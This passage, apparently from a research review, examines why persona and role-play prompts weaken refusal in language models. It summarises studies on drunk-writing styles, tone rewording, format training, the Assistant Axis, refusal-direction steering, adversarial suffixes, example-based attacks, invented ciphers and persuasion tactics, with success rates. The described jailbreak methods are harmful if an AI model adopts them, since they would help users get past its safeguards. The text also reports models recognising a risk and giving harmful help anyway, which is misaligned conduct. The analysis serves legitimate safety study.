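These results make it hard to argue that agreeableness itself makes a persona dangerous. When a prompt asked for high agreeableness and no other unusual trait, Llama and Gemma gave fewer unsafe answers than with the neutral prompt. The Qwen models gave more, but their rate of about 10% was still among their lower ones. Agreeableness had a large effect only when the researchers steered Llama.

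In the Big Five, an agreeable person is kind and cares about others, which is a reason not to help someone hurt them. A kind usher might well keep the killer's name to himself to avoid spoiling the film. The gossipy usher reveals it because he can't keep a secret, which is closer to carelessness than to kindness.

The Assistant is already polite, cooperative and thorough, and it refuses harmful requests in the same voice. A prompt that describes a friendly writer who goes into detail therefore roughly matches how the model already writes. On the imitation account, such a description gives the model little evidence that anyone other than the Assistant is writing.

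*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives a small example of how an answer's opening words affect refusal. It tested Olmo-3-7B, a base model, on safe and unsafe questions, and supplied the first words of each answer. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both kinds of question. Opening with "Okay", which can sound compliant, moved it towards the more selective refusals of its post-trained versions. The model seems to have treated the word as a sign of a kind of text in which the writer sometimes refuses.

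The always-agreeing writer differs from a merely agreeable one in that he promises never to decline, which is close to an instruction. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measured the effect of such instructions on 13 models, using two quantities from signal detection theory. The first, *d*′, measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones, and the second, *c*, measures the model's overall bias against refusing.

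The average *c* was 0.553 with system prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and every model showed a difference in the same direction. The type of prompt had a much smaller effect on *d*′. At a *d*′ of about 2.4, a typical value in the study, the standard formulas imply that switching from a prompt that favours refusing to one that favours answering cuts refusals of harmful requests from about 82% to 74% and refusals of safe requests from about 7% to 4%.

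So an ordinary instruction to answer makes a model somewhat more likely to answer any request. This effect is much smaller than that of carelessness in *Persona Non Grata*, although the studies used different models and requests. Nobody appears to have compared an agreeable persona with and without the promise never to refuse, a comparison needed to tell whether the persona adds anything to the promise.

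### Writing like a drunk person

A persona's writing style might weaken refusal even if its values have no effect. In September 2026, *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026) reported that models taught to write like drunk people became easier to jailbreak. The story covers *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026), which changed the models' style in three ways. The first was a prompt telling the model to text like a very drunk person, with spelling mistakes and occasional random replies. The second was training the model to imitate about 57,000 messages from two websites about drinking, and the third was training it with rewards for sounding drunk.

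Shetty and colleagues then sent each model 100 harmful requests. They also trained some models on ordinary conversations with typing errors added, to separate the effect of drunkenness from that of sloppy writing.

| Model | Drunk prompt | Trained on drunk messages | Trained on text with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 85% |
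| GPT-3.5 | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | not tested |

Rewarding the three open models for sounding drunk gave jailbreak success rates between 35% and 53%. The results tables don't include the rates for the same requests without any change of style, so it isn't clear how much the drunk writing raised them.

The researchers conclude that surface style alone doesn't explain the harm. But in Mistral, training on typos weakened refusal more than training on drunk messages did, and the results from prompts were also mixed. Llama 2 answered 44% of requests when a prompt asked only for spelling and grammar mistakes, compared with 31% for the drunk prompt and 17% for a sober but uninhibited persona. GPT-3.5 answered 45% with the drunk prompt, 35% with the uninhibited persona and 26% with the mistakes. With only 100 requests, some of these differences may be chance. The researchers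 also didn't train a model on the same conversations without typos, so the effect of training on casual text in general remains unknown.

The judge was also lenient, counting an answer as a success if it showed willingness and offered some seemingly related information. In one example from the paper, Llama 2 trained on the drunk messages was asked for a xenophobic speech and answered with the beginning of a speech warning against xenophobia.

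The drunk prompt succeeded much more often than the old amoral adviser prompt, which failed on every request to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It seems likely that developers had trained these models to refuse the well-known adviser prompt, and that the drunk texter was unfamiliar. The characters' willingness to comply is a less likely explanation, because it should have strongly favored the adviser.

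The finding about secrets is also less clear, because drunk writing changed GPT-4's judgments about revealing secrets but barely changed how often it disclosed them. Markovic reports that GPT-4 originally judged it acceptable to reveal a secret in 6% of test stories, which rose to 54% with the drunk prompt and 75% after training. On a separate measure, where GPT-4 wrote what a character should say, it disclosed the secret in 100% of cases originally, 97% with the drunk prompt and 96% after training.

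### Tone and wording

The user's writing style can also matter, although it gives evidence about the user rather than about who is answering. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, flattering and threatening, and sent them to 16 models. They report that this raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 57 percentage points.

That headline figure seems to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones works. Individual tones succeeded much less often. On HarmBench requests, curious wording succeeded 13.8% of the time, fearful wording 13.2% and compassionate wording 12.2%, averaged over the models. Plain wording averaged about 10.4%, based on each model's separate rate. Threatening and passive-aggressive wording succeeded less than 3% of the time. If these averages are comparable, a sympathetic tone raises the success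 rate slightly and a hostile one lowers it. Perhaps models treat a frightened or curious person as less likely to mean harm.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the requests in a neutral tone. Success rates fell sharply, which they take as evidence that tone was the cause. But many rates fell well below those for the original plain requests, so the rewriting probably removed some of the harmful content along with the tone. For one set of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 49.4% for the originals and 7.0% after the neutral rewrite.

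Other changes of wording have no consistent effect. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, compared 370 plain requests with four rewordings of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical version. Six of the 20 comparisons across five models showed a statistically significant change in harmful answers, and most of those were decreases.

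Even so, between 5% and 13% of requests that got a safe response in their plain wording got a harmful answer in at least one reworded version. In the two models where the researchers checked, repeating the plain request five times never produced a new harmful answer, so this wasn't random variation. Rewording also made models refuse 6% to 18% of harmless requests they had answered before. A persona prompt changes a lot of wording, so some requests will probably switch from refusal to compliance even if the persona itself has no effect.

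### Formats that models learn to answer

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests that asked for a particular format, such as a list, and removed the words about format, leaving only the harmful topic. Of 36 models, 32 gave more harmful answers to the full requests. This comparison changes more than style, because a bare topic doesn't clearly ask for anything. A model might refuse it or say little about it for that reason alone.

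Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, either all asking for lists or all asking for poems. After training, harmful answers increased most for requests in the same format. Whether the format words came at the start or the end of the request made little difference. Mixing in more instructions that specified no format reduced the effect.

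In a larger version with 10,000 poem instructions, the rate of harmful answers to requests for poems rose by 39.4 percentage points. Adding 50 examples of safe behaviour in varied formats limited the rise to 16.6 points. When those 50 examples were also requests for poems, the rate fell slightly below its starting level.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model which sees many harmless requests in one format learns to associate that format with complying. The model doesn't need to imagine a compliant poet for this to happen. Instruction training could produce the same association with a persona's voice if most examples in that voice were harmless requests.

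Refusals can similarly become attached to particular wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on safety examples that each contained a refusal and a reason for it. Replacing one stock refusal with 15 different phrasings made the models more willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. Keeping only the reason worked even better.

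## What changes inside the model

If a persona prompt works by making the model imitate a compliant writer, then reversing the prompt's effect on the model's persona should bring the refusals back. Testing this requires measuring persona and refusal separately in the model's activations.

### Mapping 275 characters

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis from three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they produced a list of 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role.

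A judge model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. For each role, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave one point in the space of activations. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points varied most.

The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from roles such as ghost, bard and leviathan to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. When the models answered as themselves, their activations fell only 3% of the way in from the consultant end of the range. On the next nine directions, they fell much nearer the middle. So the biggest difference between characters, as these models represent them, is how much they resemble the Assistant.

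The Assistant Axis, calculated by subtracting the roles' average from the Assistant's, points in a similar direction to the main direction of variation, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues prefer the subtraction because the main direction of variation might not correspond to the Assistant in every model.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. Gemma's main directions were almost identical before and after post-training. When the researchers steered base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences about their job, the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character from those the base model has already learned.

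To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Qwen, told to be an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made some models talk like mystics whatever their role, so the far end of the axis is a distinct character rather than just the absence of the Assistant.

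### Steering jailbreaks back towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 combinations of persona and question from the prompts that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. Depending on the model, between 65.3% and 88.5% of answers were harmful with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the questions alone. A judge model rated the answers, and its ratings matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

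Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the share of harmful answers. Steering away from it raised the share slightly, although the answers became incoherent when the steering was too strong. Since the prompts stayed the same, this is evidence that the model's position along the axis affects how harmful its answers are, and doesn't merely correlate with it.

In most cases, the steered models still answered the question, but harmlessly, and they didn't refuse much more often. When Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, it suggested vandalism. After steering, it suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators. This looks more like a change of character than the effect of a refusal direction, because steering along a refusal direction should have produced mostly refusals.

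The Assistant can answer many of the experiment's questions harmlessly, as in Shah and colleagues' own tests, so steering the model towards the Assistant may simply restore those answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the persona produces the harmful content, but weaker evidence that the persona overcomes a refusal.

The instruction-conflict account may also partly apply, because one could describe the steered model as disobeying the order to play an extremist. But obeying such an order mostly means imitating the character, as with the careless persona.

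Zhong and Li's steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B is more directly about refusals, but the results in *Persona Non Grata* suggest that this model's refusals may simply be easy to disrupt.

### Angels and demons

A model can be far from the Assistant without being harmful. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-part conversations. The model first took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, then received a harmful question, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack. The researchers followed each of 2,750 different openings with 440 harmful questions.

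The further a model was from the Assistant in the first part, the more often it gave harmful answers in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the square of the correlation). Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it sometimes did.

Much of the remaining variation presumably depends on which character the model adopts. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Imitation explains this better than the strangeness of the prompt does, since an angel is about as strange as a demon. In its summary of the research, Anthropic suggests that a model moving away from the Assistant also moves away from the safeguards that post-training attached to that character. On that view, moving away makes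 harmful answers possible, and whether the model gives them depends on its new character.

The correlation alone can't establish that the model's position on the axis affects its answers, because the role description stays in the conversation and could change both separately. The steering experiment suggests that position itself does affect the answers.

In one conversation, the shift reversed without any steering. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an information broker involved in insider trading, and its activations moved far from the Assistant. They then asked it for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby trader should do research, and the activations gradually moved back. When they next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

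The original instruction was still in the conversation, so it can't have been enough to produce compliance. However, the model may have been following old instructions less closely, and it hadn't answered the passport question before. In the researchers' larger set of simulated conversations, a model's position on the axis depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. If that holds for jailbreaks, a persona prompt has to keep its effect despite the ordinary questions that follow it.

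All three models are open and moderately sized, and the researchers tested none of them with written-out reasoning. A single straight line is probably too simple to describe a character. The persona directions together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers.

### One refusal direction, or several

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. To test whether it controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer and token in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Because the prompts stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the direction causes refusal.

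Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that the refusal direction also matters in Falcon-Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention. Most language models use attention to look back at earlier tokens, while Falcon-Mamba carries information forward in a memory that it updates at each token. The researchers took the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations, and removed it there. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 10.5% to 44.0%. When they removed a random direction instead, the share was 9.0%, so the rise wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

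Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, however. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities.

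Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, though: fewer harmful answers came with more refusals of harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a core shared by all refusals, with other features determining the style in which the model declines. A persona might therefore change how a model refuses without affecting that core.

A refusal direction can show whether a persona prompt weakens refusal, but not why. A prompt that orders the model to override refusal and one that gives it a character who wouldn't refuse could both reduce the same activations.

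### Recognising harm without refusing

A model given a persona prompt might recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Alternatively, the persona might stop the model from recognising the harm. This second possibility fits the view that jailbreaks work because they look unlike the requests used in refusal training.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal along different internal directions. According to the summary in *Minionese*, they measured harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. Steering a model towards harmfulness made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering it towards refusal tended to make it decline without changing its judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks removed the refusal even though the model still represented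 the request as harmful.

In a LessWrong post about the same work, the researchers report that a model can also do the reverse, judging a request harmless internally but refusing it anyway. So even a clear internal judgement about a request doesn't determine whether the model will comply.

Some jailbreaks also weaken the judgement, though. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training the two directions to work together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the answer begins. The results may depend on the type of attack or on where in the prompt researchers measure.

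Models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-doing*, a 2026 role-play study by Qin and colleagues, in which models acknowledged a safety risk in their reasoning and then gave harmful help. In Chowdhury and colleagues' own tests on AdvBench, letting Qwen3-14B reason before answering lowered harmful compliance with the complete wrappers only from 97.4% to 91.6%.

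This counts against the idea that role play works only by hiding the harm. It doesn't distinguish imitation from instruction conflict, because a model could detect the risk and then either stay in character or follow its instructions. Written reasoning also may not reveal what caused the answer. A sentence acknowledging the danger could be part of the performance, since many fictional villains know their actions are dangerous.

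A wrapper might also change how the model represents the user. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun and colleagues steered a model with activation directions for different kinds of user, then had it describe its own altered activations in words. In one sample, the model described someone who would probably try to sell it something or ask for personal information, and it advised caution. When asked about the nature of the request, it replied that it couldn't give guidance on harmful or unethical activities.

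A single sample only illustrates the method, but it suggests another way a persona prompt could work. If the wrapper makes the user look like an analyst with a briefing to finish, the model might help because the request seems legitimate. It could do so as the ordinary Assistant, without imitating anyone. This would explain the effect of professional personas much better than that of villains, since asking to speak to a psychopath doesn't make a user seem more trustworthy.

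### Where the difference fades

Chowdhury and colleagues measured what happens to the difference between harmful and harmless requests when a wrapper surrounds them. They used the harmful requests and harmless counterparts described earlier. For each model and layer, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Call this difference *r* for the plain requests and *d* for the same requests inside a wrapper. The score is

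(*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong with the wrapper as without it, along the same direction, and a score near 0 means hardly any of it remains. The researchers calculated the score at the words of the request and at the markers that open the Assistant's turn, which are the last tokens a model reads before it answers. The table gives the range of scores across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with each model's score averaged over the last quarter of its layers. It includes only requests that the models refused without the wrapper.

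| Requests | Result with the wrapper | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | No longer refused | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | No longer refused | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench | Still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

While the model reads the request, the difference keeps about three-quarters or more of its strength without the wrapper, whether or not the model later refuses. By the start of the answer, most of it is gone, and more is lost when the wrapper succeeds. In Llama on AdvBench, the difference at that point was 29% of its size without the wrapper, and its direction had also changed (a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the original). Multiplying the relative size by the similarity gives a score of about 0.14.

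This seems to show that the model recognises the harm but that this recognition then doesn't affect the answer, although part of the pattern follows automatically from how these models process text. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so closing instructions placed after the request can't affect the activations at the request. The persona and most of the scenario come before the request, so they could have weakened the difference there, but they did so only modestly.

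The original comparison was also flawed for Llama and the Qwen models, because their plain requests came with a system message calling the model a helpful assistant and their wrapped requests didn't. Some of the change could therefore come from removing that message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts differed only in the wrapper, and it showed the same pattern.

These scores are correlations, so Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations. At the start of the answer, they added back the part of the difference that the wrapper had removed. With the best layer and strength for each AdvBench wrapper, Llama refused 100% of the requests for which the wrapper had worked, Gemma refused 92% to 100%, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%. Removing the difference from plain requests stopped the models from refusing up to 96.8% of the requests they had previously refused.

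The researchers used the same requests to build and test these edits, then chose the best settings, so the figures are best cases. The edit also didn't always work. In Qwen3-14B, it raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points with the red-team wrapper but by only 0.2 with the military one.

Still, the activations at the start of the answer clearly influence whether these models refuse. The repair provides much less evidence about what weakened the refusals, since a strong push towards refusal might stop any kind of jailbreak.

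### Undoing one part of the wrapper

A better test of imitation reverses only the change that the persona causes. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for each part of the military and red-team wrappers. They averaged the model's activations at the start of the answer with and without the part, and took the difference. They then left the part in the prompt and used the difference to steer the activations towards where they would have been without it.

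The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points. The figures for the scenario and the closing instructions come from a prompt that contained both but no persona, and those for the persona come from a prompt that contained all three.

| Part whose effect they reversed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
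| Closing instructions | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Persona | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Reversing the persona's effect did almost nothing in three of the four models, while reversing the scenario's effect prevented many harmful answers in all four. At first sight, these results seem to count against the imitation account.

But the persona edit had little to reverse. In the same experiment, adding the persona to the prompt had raised harmful compliance by an average of about 12 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and had lowered it in both Qwen models. Reversing the persona's internal effect lowered compliance by similar amounts, about 16 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and had no real effect in the Qwen models. This agrees with the imitation account's prediction, but only Gemma's result is large enough to hold even if the judge made the worst possible mistakes.

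These tests are more reliable than the repair experiment because they used requests that the researchers had kept out of the calculation of the directions. However, most of those requests had already appeared in the team's earlier analyses of Llama.

The scenario might also work partly through imitation, since a briefing or an exercise suggests a certain kind of author even if the prompt doesn't describe one. Chowdhury and colleagues investigated this in Llama by identifying the components that carried the scenario's effect. Three attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) in one layer stood out. Replacing their output with what they produced without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points, while doing the same to random groups of heads didn't have this effect. Inserting their output from the scenario into a prompt without one raised harmful compliance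 by only 20.5 points. The jailbreak in this wrapper therefore depends heavily on these heads, but they are much less able to produce it on their own.

The researchers suspected that the heads might distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in which of these they asked the model to do, then swapped the heads' outputs between the two prompts in each pair. The swap changed harmful compliance by more than 40 points, but swapping outputs between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed it. The heads may be responding to particular words rather than to play-acting, so we can't tell from this test whether the scenario works through imitation.

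Some of the edits also caused many unnecessary refusals. Reversing the scenario's effect raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma. With the military wrapper, editing Gemma at one layer raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.6% to 100%. Its answers still became more useful, because 43.4% now included some safe help along with the refusal, whereas 81.8% had been repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the edit.

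These edits seem to have made the models more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones, which an edit that only restored the model's judgement should not have affected. This makes the edits weaker evidence about personas or scenarios, because the direction associated with a part of the wrapper may overlap with the refusal direction.

### Persona and refusal as two directions

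Bosco and Srinivasan tried to deal with the overlap by changing persona and refusal separately. They gave Falcon-Mamba 200 harmful requests inside a DAN-style role-play prompt. Amplifying refusal raised the number of answers that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169, but in 28 cases the model explicitly went on to help anyway. As a result, amplifying refusal worked less well against this prompt than against attacks without a persona.

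A refusing start was not enough to keep the model refusing, which suggests that refusal depends on more than the first few tokens. On the imitation account, a disclaimer is evidence that the Assistant is writing, but the persona prompt is still evidence that the character is, so the model can return to the character as the answer continues.

The researchers therefore found a second direction, which they call the persona direction, by measuring what the role-play prompt added to the activations for a harmful request. This let them suppress the persona, amplify refusal, or do both. They later ran the same kind of test on Mistral-7B with a prompt based on a Machiavellian character. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

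| Change to the activations | Falcon-Mamba, DAN-style prompt | Mistral-7B, Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Refusal amplified | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona had almost no effect by itself. In Falcon-Mamba, the difference was two points, or four answers out of 200. If the persona alone were preventing refusals, suppressing it should have brought them back, so this result counts against the simplest version of the imitation account.

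But once the researchers had also amplified refusal, suppressing the persona reduced unsafe answers by another 20.5 points in Falcon-Mamba and 72 in Mistral. Something in the persona direction was evidently weakening refusal, even though removing it on its own wasn't enough to make the model refuse. The prompt may weaken refusal through both the character it describes and the orders it gives, in which case suppressing the character would leave the effect of the orders in place.

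It's also unclear how much of this direction comes from the persona. The researchers derived it from everything the role-play prompt adds, which includes rules, length and an unusual format as well as a character, so "wrapper direction" might be a better name. Comparing it with the direction for an equally long wrapper of rules with no character would help show what the persona contributes.

How closely the persona and refusal directions align depends on where one measures them. Each layer of a model adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. In this running total, the two directions were strongly aligned in Mistral and Llama, with cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.76. In the output of the attention mechanism, before it joins the total, the similarities were between −0.11 and 0.17, so the directions were almost independent. When the researchers removed the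 persona and pushed towards refusal in Mistral's running total, all the answers remained unsafe, because removing the persona also cancelled the push towards refusal.

A jailbreak persona can shift a model's activations towards the refusal direction, perhaps because researchers compute that direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The direction therefore partly measures how harmful a prompt looks, and a jailbreak persona probably makes a prompt look more harmful. If so, the activations can move along the refusal direction while the model becomes less likely to refuse, and a simple measure of overlap can't show whether an edit acted on the persona.

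The method didn't carry over well to other cases. On Mistral, making both changes against the DAN-style prompt reduced unsafe answers only from 86.0% to 51.0%. In another test on the same model, amplifying refusal alone raised unsafe answers to that prompt from 63.5% to 78.0%. The combined change also failed in RWKV-6 and Zamba2, two models with different designs. The researchers couldn't test it against the Machiavellian prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, because that prompt already worked only 1% of the time.

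## Jailbreaks that use no persona

Several kinds of jailbreak succeed without describing a character. Whether their success counts against the imitation account depends on how much the account is meant to explain and on what these attacks change inside the model.

The claim that imitation causes jailbreaks can mean three things. The weakest version is that imitation is sufficient for some jailbreaks, meaning that a change of persona can produce harmful compliance without help from orders or strange formats. The strongest is that imitation is necessary for all jailbreaks, so every successful attack must change the model's persona. The third is that imitation is one of several ways to weaken refusal. Attacks that use no persona can't refute the weakest version, and they refute the strongest only if they leave the model's persona unchanged, which is hard to establish.

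### Strings of nonsense

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find short strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply when a user adds them to a harmful request. In tests on models that are now old, the attack got the open model Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Strings found on open models also worked on commercial models of the same period that the researchers couldn't inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

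Suppose a member of the film club could get the killer's name by typing a line of scrambled words and brackets after the question. Nothing in the prompt would describe or suggest an usher for the model to imitate.

Marks and colleagues accept that such strings seem to conflict with their persona selection model, since they doubt that a model predicts the Assistant will be more helpful to people who type them. They reply that the strings exploit bugs in the network, which still portrays the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to making a character behave differently by getting the story's author drunk. The search looks for strings that make the answer open compliantly, and after that the most likely continuation is more compliance.

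### What would count against the reply

Researchers could test the reply's claim about openings. If the string works through the opening, replacing that opening with a refusal should remove most of the string's effect, and supplying the same opening without the string should produce nearly as many harmful answers. If the string still produced harmful help after a refusing start, that would count against the reply. Such a result is plausible, since Bosco and Srinivasan saw a role-play prompt do this in 28 of 200 cases.

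Even if the prediction held, it wouldn't support the persona explanation over the simpler explanation that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

The part about bugs is much harder to test, because one can blame a bad portrayal for almost anything the Assistant wouldn't normally do. But Marks and colleagues offer a criterion when they discuss odd mistakes, such as a model stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known any better, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think only the coded message would be evidence against the persona selection model.

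This criterion isn't much use for jailbreaks. To fail it, a model would have to use the Assistant's words for something other than portraying the Assistant, and a harmful answer after a nonsense string is hardly evidence of that. Under this reply, the model can still always be portraying somebody, but only if the portrayal can go wrong for reasons unrelated to who that somebody is. In effect, this means imitation isn't necessary for every jailbreak, because something else produces the compliant opening. That is compatible with the position of Marks and colleagues, who never said that personas explain everything.

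A better way to test the reply would be to check what else the string changes. If it corrupts the portrayal of the Assistant, it should also disrupt the Assistant's manner, its description of itself and its answers to harmless questions. If only refusal changes, calling the effect "corruption" adds nothing to saying that the string weakens refusal.

The closest evidence comes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 strings on the other 99 requests. In a check, the judge model's labels matched human labels 98.65% of the time.

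The main thing that strings that worked on new requests had in common was that they pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. Changes in other directions mattered less, and how much they mattered depended on the model. Requests that initially aligned less with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string carried over from one to the other. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

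This looks more like damage to refusal specifically than to the Assistant as a whole. The researchers measured activations before the model had written anything, so refusal was already weaker when the answer began. But a search for strings that produce compliant openings will naturally find strings that weaken refusal. The researchers also didn't measure whether the strings moved the model along a persona direction such as the Assistant Axis.

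Role-play prompts may affect the activations differently. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests on Mistral and Llama, these prompts pushed the activations partly towards refusal, at least by one measure. The two studies used different models and methods, so the contrast may not hold up. If it does, nonsense strings and role play don't produce the same internal shift, although the bold claim requires that they do.

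### Examples and encodings

Prompts made of many sample exchanges fit the imitation account much better, because the examples can show what a persona is like without describing it.

*I am large, I contain multitudes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which models answered nonsensical yes-or-no questions, in some cases after giving dangerous advice. The researchers then put the questions and the one-word answers into a new context. Models that saw answers given after dangerous advice became more likely to give unsafe advice themselves, even though the questions had nothing to do with such advice.

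The models don't seem to have been following an instruction. The format was the same whichever answers the prompt contained, so its strangeness doesn't explain the difference. The models seem to have inferred something about who gave the answers. Another possible, simpler explanation is that models say yes more often after giving dangerous advice, and that a prompt full of yeses makes them more agreeable about everything. The result is therefore most convincing if both sets of answers contain the same number of yeses. Unsafe advice also isn't necessarily the kind of help that models are trained to refuse.

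Attacks built from examples still work on fairly recent models. According to *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026), one such attack reached a 24% success rate on HarmBench in tests of OpenAI models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 Pro.

Encoded requests are harder for the imitation account to explain. A request in Base64 is the same request, with no character or sample answers added, and it isn't obvious why the encoding would make the model more likely to imitate a compliant writer. Wei and colleagues' explanation, that safety training covers such inputs poorly, seems more natural.

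Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that newer models' safety training probably includes common ciphers such as Base64. But they found that better reasoning lets a model decode ciphers that a user has just invented, which no safety training could have included. So a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak this way, even if its Assistant persona is no weaker.

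Translating requests into rare languages may work for the same reason, when it works at all. A stricter judge scored nearly all the apparent successes of Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack as failures.

Encodings are better evidence against the bold claim than for it, until somebody finds that encoded requests move a model away from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. A defender of the claim could expect this shift, because a page of code might suggest a document with no Assistant in it.

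### Ordinary persuasion

Jailbreaks that rely on persuasion need neither a persona nor an odd format. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested seven principles of influence drawn from the work of psychologist Robert Cialdini. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Each conversation included a request for help making one of six regulated substances.

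For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers that held back key details, and full answers. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

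| Principle | What the prompt adds | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request comes first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | An admired expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done a favour | 24% | 31% |

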